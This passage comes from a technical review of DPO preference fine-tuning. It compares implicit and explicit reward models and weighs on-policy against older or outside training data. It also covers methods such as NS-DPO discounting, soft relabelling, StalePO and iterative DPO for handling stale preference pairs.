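DPO would make better use of old pairs if its implicit reward generalized well to new responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on test pairs similar to the training data. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate.

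One of their tests, which used the same prompts but responses from newer Llama 3 models, resembles the situation of a developer with an old batch. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the explicit reward model. The difference also affected the resulting policies. Two further rounds of DPO raised a model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new responses, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

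In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which reflects much of the response's meaning. Raising one response's score therefore tends to raise the scores of others with similar representations. DPO's implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can lower it for another that means the same thing in different words.

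Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. Training always favoured agreement, expressed in four fixed phrasings. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these phrasings perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of them correctly.

The difference was smaller on realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset of general chat.

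| Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

A newer policy often expresses the same content in a different style, which is more like paraphrasing than a change of subject. An explicit reward model should therefore apply what it learned from old pairs to the newer responses better than DPO's implicit reward does. The last row shows that this isn't always true. If the newer responses differ because the prompts cover new subjects, the implicit reward may do as well or better.

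An accurate implicit reward doesn't guarantee good responses. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell whether a route through a network of points visits each point exactly once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no correct routes. Similarly, a policy can learn to rank the responses in an old batch correctly without getting better at writing the ones it ranks highly.

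## Experiments on how recent DPO data should be

There are several theoretical reasons why DPO might learn better from pairs near the current policy, but the size of the benefit can't be derived from them. In experiments since 2024, the policy's own responses have mostly worked better, although responses from stronger or more varied models sometimes work as well or better. Few of these experiments compare a model's new responses with its older ones, which is the choice a developer with several batches has to make.

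### The 2024 comparisons

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, which differ in both the loss function and the source of the responses, so their comparison can't show whether the source itself matters. In 2024, several groups tried to separate the two factors by comparing offline training, on stored responses, with online training, in which the policy generates new responses as it learns.

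*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale language models. The online methods got their labels from a reward model trained on the same preference data that the offline methods used, so sampling from the policy added no new human judgements. Sampling from the policy still generally gave better results, and it helped most when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. When the reference model already gave good responses a high probability, supervised finetuning on stored responses could be enough.

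Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind also held the loss function fixed in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a set target instead of widening it indefinitely. The offline policy trained on the stored responses in four public datasets. The online policy trained on its own responses, labelled by a preference model trained on the same datasets. A separate "golden" preference model then judged both policies.

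Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and general chatbot conversations. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and hardly tuned the online one, so poor tuning of the offline version probably doesn't explain the gap.

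Tang and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither the online data's wider coverage nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly accounted for it, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training did improve when the stored responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy. This is the most direct support for the reason Llama 3's developers gave for using recent pairs. Offline policies were also better than online ones at telling good responses from bad but worse at writing good ones, much as Razin and colleagues' model ranked routes correctly but couldn't produce one.

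Guo and colleagues instead used online AI feedback, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as a form of online DPO in which a language model picks the better of the policy's two responses. The loss and prompts can match those of offline DPO, but the annotating model provides new judgements throughout training. Any advantage over a stored dataset could therefore come from better labels as well as newer responses.

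### How often to refresh the responses

A developer who collects data in rounds can't get new human labels after every training step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how DPO performs when its training data lags behind the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on responses from a copy of itself, and varied how often they updated the copy to match the model in training. A program checked answers to math problems, and a reward model scored responses to chat prompts.

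The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark after training on mathematics, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on chat. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges responses against those of a GPT-4 model. The win rates here are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Updates to the copy that writes responses | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | 47.4% | 27.3% |
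| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. In chat, updating every 5 or 10 steps came close to fully online training, but Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable with their chat settings. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, and the model went through all of them in 32 steps.

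The offline run is the closest to Llama 3's DPO. Its responses came from the model at the start of DPO, and a batch of human comparisons can hardly be more recent than that, so even the newest batch seems to go out of date while the policy trains on it. A batch from several rounds earlier should be even worse, though Lanchantin and colleagues didn't train on one.

The age of the data may not explain the whole difference. In some runs, they updated the reference model along with the copy, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The updated copies may also have produced more varied responses. Because a reward model chose the winners in chat, some of the large gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 may reflect preferences that the reward model shares with the benchmark's judge.

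*AIPO* (2024) reports a similar result. With the total amount of synthetic data fixed, splitting it into more rounds with fewer pairs in each gave a higher peak score and steadier training. Both the model that wrote the responses and the reference model changed in each round, so either could have caused the gain. The repeated rounds also made the model more prone to writing overly long answers. The researchers settled on 20,000 pairs per round, far fewer than the largest of Llama 2's weekly batches.

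More recent responses may also reduce the need for the extra loss term that Llama 3's developers used to keep chosen responses likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which trained in rounds on tasks with correct answers, found such a term helpful. With more frequent updates, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the term in mathematics, because the probability of chosen responses didn't fall much without it.

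### When other models write better responses

A drawback of on-policy responses is that even the best of them may be poor if the policy is weak. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the quality of each response matters. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised finetuning and used a reward model to sort several responses to each prompt into five levels of quality.

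In one comparison on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. Changing the chosen response from a low-quality one to the best available increased the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and replaced the rejected response with a high-quality one, the win rate fell only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

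This is another reason to prefer recent batches. If the model has improved, the chosen responses in an old batch are usually worse than those in a new one, and DPO on the old batch trains the policy to make those older responses more likely. Their lower quality would then cause harm even if the policy still produced similar responses. Old responses that people edited heavily may be an exception, since they may be better than anything the current policy writes.

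Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, studied how the answer changes as a model improves. They ran two rounds of DPO on several models, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the current model's own in each round. The same small preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent.

| Responses used for DPO | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
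|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round: UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round: own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds: UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Two rounds: UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Two rounds: own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Two rounds: own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on UltraFeedback. Zephyr, a weaker model, did best when it trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second. Phi-2 scored slightly higher with UltraFeedback in every comparison, though it barely improved with either.

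Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from good responses. They tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

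At that stage, Zephyr's own responses raised its win rate by 12.5 points, more than Llama 3's responses did. Llama 3 had a win rate of 24.6% before any DPO, higher than Zephyr's 20.8% after its first round, so the quality of the model that wrote the responses doesn't seem to explain the difference. The result suggests that using responses close to the policy's own helps in itself once the policy is good enough.

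To tell which stage a model has reached, Sun and colleagues had the preference model compare the policy's responses with the stored ones for the same prompts. Under this test, the policy's responses are the better training data if they win more often. The test was wrong once for the three models in the table. After a first round on its own data, Zephyr's responses won slightly more often, but UltraFeedback still gave the larger gain in the second round.

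A developer could apply the same test to an old batch. If the model has improved since that batch was collected, its current responses should usually win, so the test would normally favour the newest data. If the old responses won on some group of prompts, the model might have become worse at those prompts, or the batch might contain unusually good edited text.

Whether responses are old or new may matter less than how the developer trains on them. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another method, SLiC-HF, a second round on Llama 3's own responses cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The same sequence had produced a large gain with DPO.

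### Tasks with and without a right answer

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that the better source of responses depends on the task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, with a reward model labeling the pairs. They compared win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by type of prompt.

| Type of prompt | Advantage of on-policy responses |
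|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Answer length didn't explain the difference. Possibly, when a problem has a right answer, a model learns more about its mistakes from its own attempts. For a story or a recommendation, many different answers can be good, and other models' answers may include kinds that the policy rarely produces. Tang and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since general chatbot conversations were among the tasks where online training had a small advantage.

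Across all prompts, the difference nearly disappeared. The Llama 3.1 model reached 27.3% with its own responses and 27.9% with UltraFeedback's. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a slightly older Llama 3 model of the same size scored 6.3 points higher with its own responses than with UltraFeedback's. The base models and prompts were similar, so the labelling models, the selection of pairs or the training settings probably caused some of the discrepancy.

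Training settings can have large effects. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run also trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from the model before DPO and reached 53.2% on the same benchmark, but they used a different reward model and far more passes over a much smaller set of prompts. A result that favours one source of responses by two or three points may therefore not hold under another developer's settings.

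Evidence from other languages points in the same direction but is weak. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model, with DPO on prompts in seven languages. They generated 64 responses per prompt and chose pairs by reward-model score. The responses came from EuroLLM itself in one version and from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, in another.

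Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data. But when they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain over the original model was only about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's responses and 0.2 with Aya's, and Danish improved more with Aya's. The smaller model probably also wrote worse responses, which could explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also got the opposite result from Lanchantin and colleagues when they moved to fully online DPO. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. They suggest that the online policy was exploiting the reward model's biases, but describe the result as only suggestive because they tested one method in one language with fewer responses per prompt.

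### Mixing current responses with others

Li and Khashabi also trained on an equal mixture of both sources, with the same total number of pairs as each source alone. They repeated this for two starting models and with prompts and responses from a second public dataset, HelpSteer2. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates.

| Starting model and dataset | Off-policy only | On-policy only | Equal mixture |
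|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture beat the single sources by about 6 points on average for Tülu 3 and 3 points for Llama 3.1. Mixing the sources in equal shares also worked better than the other proportions Li and Khashabi tried on UltraFeedback.

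Variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Asking Llama 3.1 for different answers or raising its sampling temperature made its responses more varied, but they became worse as variety increased, and none of these versions matched the mixture. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so they can differ from the policy's responses and still be good.

Li and Khashabi also compared ways to select a subset of UltraFeedback pairs. Keeping the pairs with the best responses usually worked better than keeping those the starting model was most likely to produce. Adding only the best 40% of UltraFeedback to an equal amount of on-policy data improved the mixture further. If the same holds for a developer's own data, an old pair with good responses could be more useful than a pair with poor responses that is closer to the policy.

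He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that how the sources are combined within a pair also matters. Starting from Tülu 3, they collected four on-policy responses and four from other models for each prompt, and a language model scored them from 0 to 9. They trained on 30,000 pairs in each experiment and kept the distribution of score differences within pairs the same across experiments. Models trained on pairs of one on-policy response and one response from another model scored 1.38 points higher on average than models trained only on pairs from other models, and 2.56 points higher than models trained only on on-policy pairs.

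In this mixture, the chosen response could come from either source. When He and colleagues took every chosen response from one source and every rejected response from the other, the results were much worse, although half of the responses were still on-policy.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From either source | From either source | 29.4 |
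| On-policy | From other models | 23.4 |
| From other models | On-policy | 15.9 |

The model had averaged 16.9 on these benchmarks before DPO, so always using its own responses as the rejected ones made it slightly worse. He and colleagues think the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality.

A result from Pan and colleagues shows why DPO is prone to this. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen and rejected responses for a prompt are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

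$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A response that appears twice as often among chosen responses as among rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to one that appears equally often in both. If every chosen response comes from outside models, traits typical of those models get this advantage whether or not they improve the response. When both sources appear among both the chosen and the rejected responses, the effects of their general traits mostly cancel out.

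Pooling old and new batches shouldn't normally cause this problem. Annotators usually compare responses from models of the same period, so an old model's habits appear among both the chosen and the rejected responses. But if a developer paired old responses with new ones and the new response nearly always won, the policy might learn the new model's habits rather than what made its responses better.

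Pan and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict He and colleagues on one point. Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu 3, chose good outside responses and always rejected the policy's own, yet the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6%, about the same as after supervised finetuning on the chosen responses alone (35.8%). The reason may be that their policy kept generating new responses to reject. As the policy became more like the outside models, so did the rejected responses, and the difference between the two sources shrank. He and colleagues' rejected responses stayed fixed, so training kept pushing the policy away from its original style. This explanation is uncertain because the chosen responses and benchmarks also differed.

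A small amount of on-policy data can also be enough. When Pan and colleagues included 10% on-policy data in a set with high-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With poorer chosen responses, including 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Math scores also rose slightly, but the truthfulness score fell by about two points with the high-quality data.

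### From other models' responses to a developer's own old ones

In most of these offline experiments, the on-policy data came from the model at the start of DPO, so it is a fair stand-in for the newest batch. UltraFeedback is a poorer stand-in for an old batch. It helped weak models because it contained better responses than they could write, and its many sources provided variety. A developer's earlier models are usually worse than the current one and share many of its habits, so their responses offer less of either benefit. However, those responses are also closer to the policy than most outside responses, so they may be less disruptive.

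The labels in these experiments also differ from a production team's. Nearly all came from a reward model or language model, so the researchers could label new responses as cheaply as old ones and by the same standard. A team that relies on human annotators may have ten old comparisons for every new one. Those old labels could be worth keeping even if the responses are less useful, because they contain human judgements that a reward model may have learned imperfectly.

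Most of the mixture experiments also keep the total number of pairs fixed, so adding data from one source means removing data from the other. A developer with several batches can instead keep all the new pairs and add old ones, as Wolf and colleagues did for their reward models.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared DPO trained on data from all rounds with DPO trained on only the latest round. Nie and colleagues' test on real users varied the age of the prompts and used reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds but never trained on both sets together. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used only the newest data in each round. It suggested that adding the earlier data might improve performance further, but left this to future work.

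A direct test would need at least three DPO runs from the same starting model. One would train on the newest batch alone and another on all the batches. A third would train on as many new pairs as the full collection contains, to show how much of any gain came from having more data. If the run on all batches beat the run on the newest batch, Llama 3's developers were discarding useful data, and if it did worse, old pairs were harmful even as a supplement. Each run would also need the same number of training steps, or separate tuning, because the larger datasets would otherwise get more training. Testing whether the result holds when annotators' preferences change would require human labels from several real rounds.

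## Discounting, relabelling and regenerating old preference data

Nearly all the DPO experiments so far varied where the responses came from and assumed that the labels were right. In a project that runs for a year or more, the labels can go out of date too. An old preference pair can have three faults. The current policy may rarely write responses like the two in the pair. People may now prefer the rejected response. Or the label may still be right, but the chosen response is worse than what the current policy writes.

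These faults can occur separately. If annotators once preferred a correct but clumsy explanation to a wrong one, the label is still correct, but DPO on this pair could teach a better model to write clumsily. If they preferred a long answer to a short one and the developer now wants brevity, the label is wrong even if the policy still writes both kinds of answer.

Dropping old batches removes pairs with any of these faults, along with many pairs that have none. The alternatives depend on the fault.

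| Fault | How a developer can check for it | Alternative to dropping the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Responses unlike the policy's own | Compute their log-probabilities under the current policy | Generate new responses to the same prompt |
| Outdated label | Ask annotators to judge a sample of old pairs again | Give the pair less weight, or relabel it |
| Chosen response worse than the policy's own | Ask annotators to compare it with a new response | Generate new responses, or learn from the pair without copying it |

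Outdated labels are the main threat to training a reward model on every batch.

### Giving older pairs less weight

The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the hidden scores behind people's choices never change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the scores depend on the time $t$ of the comparison:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,t) - r(x,y_r,t)\big)$$

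The developer wants to know the present scores, but most of the comparisons reflect earlier ones. Son and colleagues fit the present scores to all the comparisons and multiply the loss for pair $i$ by $\gamma^{a_i}$. Here $a_i$ is the pair's age in batches, which is 0 for the newest batch, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. For a reward model, this gives

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

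Replacing each score with $\beta$ times a log-ratio, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss for non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO:

$$L_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_{c,i}) - \beta\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_{r,i})\big)$$

Each pair's gradient is also multiplied by $\gamma^{a_i}$, so an old pair pushes the policy in the same direction as before, but less strongly.

A $\gamma$ close to 1 gives every pair nearly the same weight, which amounts to training on cumulative data, while a $\gamma$ close to 0 leaves only the newest batch with much influence. With $k$ equal batches, the newest has $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^k)$ of the total weight. The table shows the effect for six batches. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted batches whose average would have the same amount of random noise, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum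 of their squares.

| $\gamma$ | Newest batch's share | Oldest batch's share | Equivalent number of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.9% | 14.6% | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 27.1% | 8.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.8% | 1.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Near 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 1.0 |

A $\gamma$ of 0.8 roughly halves the oldest batch's influence and keeps most of the statistical value of six batches. This suits preferences that change slowly better than a sudden, recent change. If the developer changed the guidelines just before the newest batch, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 would leave 73% of the weight on the old preference. The new preference gets most of the weight only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.51, and by then the six batches are worth about three. A developer who knows when the guidelines changed and which prompts the change affects can do better by relabelling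 or dropping the older pairs for those prompts.

Age is also a crude guide to whether a label still holds, because a preference about tone may change within a month while a correct solution to an equation stays correct. A developer could use a different $\gamma$ for each capability, though Son and colleagues used a single value for each dataset.

#### How much discounting is best

Son and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a policy trained in this way can fall short of the best one. The error has two sources. Random noise in the labels matters less when more pairs count, while drift matters less when old pairs count for little. For a simplified class of policies with $d$ parameters, they balance the two by setting

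$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $B$ limits how much the best policy's parameters change over the whole period. More drift calls for a smaller $\gamma$. For a fixed $B$, the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Standard guarantees without drift need only four times as many. Developers don't know $B$, so they would have to choose $\gamma$ by testing several values on recent comparisons.

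#### Experiments with simulated drift

Their first experiment used an artificial problem with 16 possible responses and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences changed gradually during the middle third of the period and stayed fixed before and after it. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences least accurately. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

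They also tried a sliding window, which keeps recent pairs at full weight and drops the rest. A window of 33 steps, which covered only the last stable period, eventually did about as well as NS-DPO. A window of 10 steps reached a similar accuracy, though training took longer. Windows that included pairs from the period of change did worse. In this small problem, dropping old data slowed training but reduced accuracy only slightly.

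For their other experiments, Son and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They created drift in three ways:

- Labels based on survey answers moved gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- On UltraFeedback, one reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones. When the two disagreed on no more than 70% of the pairs, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. When they disagreed on more and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences.
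- On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the labels switched from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones. NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. Across the experiments with sudden changes, its lead reached as much as 20 points.

NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback data without preference drift. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences had changed, made no meaningful difference.

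The discounting in the first two of these experiments was stronger than it looks. $\gamma$ was 0.95, but there were 100 time steps, so the newest sixth of the data carried about 58% of the weight. A developer with six batches would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.43 to give the newest batch the same weight. For the harmlessness data with sudden changes, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer may not know.

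They measured accuracy with DPO's implicit reward and didn't evaluate responses written by the trained language models. A model can rank responses almost perfectly and still write bad ones, as the experiment with routes through a network showed. They also assigned pairs to time steps independently of which model had written the responses, so only the labels went out of date. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, each batch had newer responses, but the labels never went out of date. Neither study shows what happens when responses and labels both change, as they do in a real project.

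The simulated drift was also severe. For the survey data, Son and colleagues kept only responses whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. Meta's AI-character team saw little conflict between batches while its annotation guidelines stayed largely the same, so a developer with stable guidelines may not need to discount old data much.

### Replacing the labels

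Discounting reduces the influence of an outdated label but doesn't correct it. To correct it, a developer can keep both old responses and replace the label. Asking annotators to judge old pairs again costs about as much as asking them to compare new responses, so it makes most sense for small samples or rare skills. A reward model can relabel a whole batch cheaply.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested a mild form of relabelling. They trained a separate preference model, in effect a reward model, on a fixed set of pairs. They then used it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the chosen response in each pair. During DPO, they replaced the certain label with the target

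$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\alpha = 0$ trains the policy only on the preference model's estimates. In that case, if $\hat p$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios imply the same probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means a difference of about 4 between the two log-ratios, which ordinary DPO would keep widening. If $\hat p$ is 0.3, the target favours the response that the annotator rejected.

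In a controlled experiment, softer preference labels raised the average win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 63.26% with ordinary DPO to 67.95%. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's responses and with the chosen responses in the dataset, and the figures average the two win rates. Both methods used the same pairs, so the gain came from the labels.

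Soft labels of this kind correct random mistakes but not drift, because a preference model trained on old labels learns the old preferences and would repeat them when it relabels. To update old pairs, it would have to learn mainly from comparisons made under the current guidelines, or from all comparisons with older ones weighted less. Zhang and colleagues didn't test labels that had changed over time.

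Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels do more damage in DPO than in a reward model. They labelled every training pair at random, leaving nothing useful to learn, and trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model for three passes over the data, one as a reward model and one with DPO. The reward model couldn't fit the random labels. The DPO model memorised almost all of them, and its loss on correctly labelled test pairs rose. DPO can adjust the probability of every token in a response, while the reward model's output layer produces only one score for the whole response. The experiment used ten times the learning rate of their normal DPO runs, which also made only one pass over the data, so ordinary training would probably memorise less. But the result gives developers a reason to be more careful about old labels when choosing pairs for DPO.

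### Learning from old corrections without copying them

Relabelling doesn't help when the label is right but the policy writes better responses than the chosen one. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in machine translation at Amazon. Human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, which gave preference pairs with the edited translation as chosen and the raw one as rejected. Amazon then moved to a much stronger model, GPT-OSS 120B, whose translations were usually better than the old edited ones.

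The editors had corrected the old translations, so their versions kept much of the old wording. In the English-to-Hindi data, 55.3% of the edited segments were closer to the old system's output and 23.7% were closer to the new model's. But the edits were still useful because, for instance, the editors had replaced formal Hindi words with conversational ones, as Amazon's style guide specified, and the new model often failed to do this.

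Dhaipule and colleagues call a preference dataset stale when, for a substantial share of its pairs, the chosen response beats the model's own on a few aspects of quality and loses on the rest. They wanted to teach the model why the edited version was better than the raw one, without making either more likely. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the main part of their loss is

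$$\sigma(s_c) - \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

The first term falls as the chosen response becomes less likely. The second falls as the gap between the two responses grows. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the two terms' effects on the chosen response cancel and the loss pushes down only the rejected response. Suppose $s_c$ is still 0 and $s_r$ has reached −1. The slope of $\sigma$ is then 0.250 for the first term and 0.197 for the second. The loss now pushes the chosen response down with a strength of $0.250 - 0.197 = 0.053$ and the rejected one with a strength of 0.197, so the rejected one falls faster. DPO would instead push the chosen response up at this point.

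Pushing two responses down raises the question of where their probability goes. StalePO therefore includes an anchor, a penalty that applies whenever the policy gives its own original translation $y_b$ a lower probability than the reference model does:

$$\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

The final component is a token-level term added to each implicit reward. It measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's at every position in the response. A log-ratio for the whole response can miss such changes because a rise at one position can cancel a fall at another.

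Another language model checked each translated segment for style, fluency, accuracy and four other aspects. The table shows the change from the original model in the share of Hindi segments that passed all seven checks.

| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning on the edited translations | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
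| Downward loss alone | +0.6 |
| Downward loss with the anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. Supervised finetuning brought the model's translations much closer to the old edits but hardly improved their quality, which supports the view that the edits were poor examples to copy. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. In their results, no single part works alone, but the downward loss and the anchor together gave half of the full gain.

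Despite the improvement, the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points, or 3.5 according to the translators, partly because the model left more short passages untranslated. For Turkish, the gain was only 4.6 points, and translators didn't check it. A classifier had selected the Hindi edits for their lessons about style and punctuation, whereas the Turkish data was unfiltered. This selection may have made the old pairs more useful, but the original model was also better at Turkish, so it had less room to improve.

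It's unclear how well this would work for ordinary chat data. An edited translation differs from the raw one in a few places, usually for a reason, but two chat responses to the same prompt can differ in almost every sentence, which makes it harder to isolate what the annotator liked. StalePO is also the wrong choice when the old response is better in every respect than anything the policy writes, since the policy should then copy it.

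### Generating new responses

A more common option is to use the old comparisons only to train a reward model, and to run DPO on new responses. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair for DPO. Repeating this with each new policy is called iterative DPO.

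Regeneration replaces unfamiliar responses with ones that are close to on-policy. It also replaces chosen responses that the current policy can improve on, since each new chosen response is the best of several from that policy. It does not correct outdated labels. A reward model that learned to favour long answers will also choose long answers among the new responses.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave an early theoretical account of this method in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Some members of the same team later published a full open recipe in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They trained a reward model on a broad mixture of public preference data and ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 20,000 new prompts in each round. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 10.2% after supervised finetuning,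 22.5% after one stage of ordinary DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. Some of the gain may come from the reward model's broad training data and not only from the newer responses.

#### Which pairs each round uses

Dong and colleagues' algorithm runs DPO in each round on every pair generated so far, along with any initial preference data, and uses the original finetuned model as the reference throughout. Xiong and colleagues also restarted the policy from that model in each round.

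To save time, Dong and colleagues departed from their own algorithm in their experiments and continued each round from the previous round's policy. They say that this halved the training time and that the policy still saw the same data, in a different order. The halving makes sense if each round trained only on its new pairs. With three equal batches, that takes three batches' worth of training, compared with six for restarting each round on all the data so far.

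They noticed no loss of performance from this change, though they give no figures. This is weak support for training DPO on the latest batch alone, because the final policy had trained on the older pairs in earlier rounds and kept some of what it learned. In Llama 3, where each round started afresh, the pairs dropped from DPO had no such direct influence. Dong and colleagues' generated pairs were also all at most two rounds old and labelled by the same reward model.

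#### The value of a separate reward model

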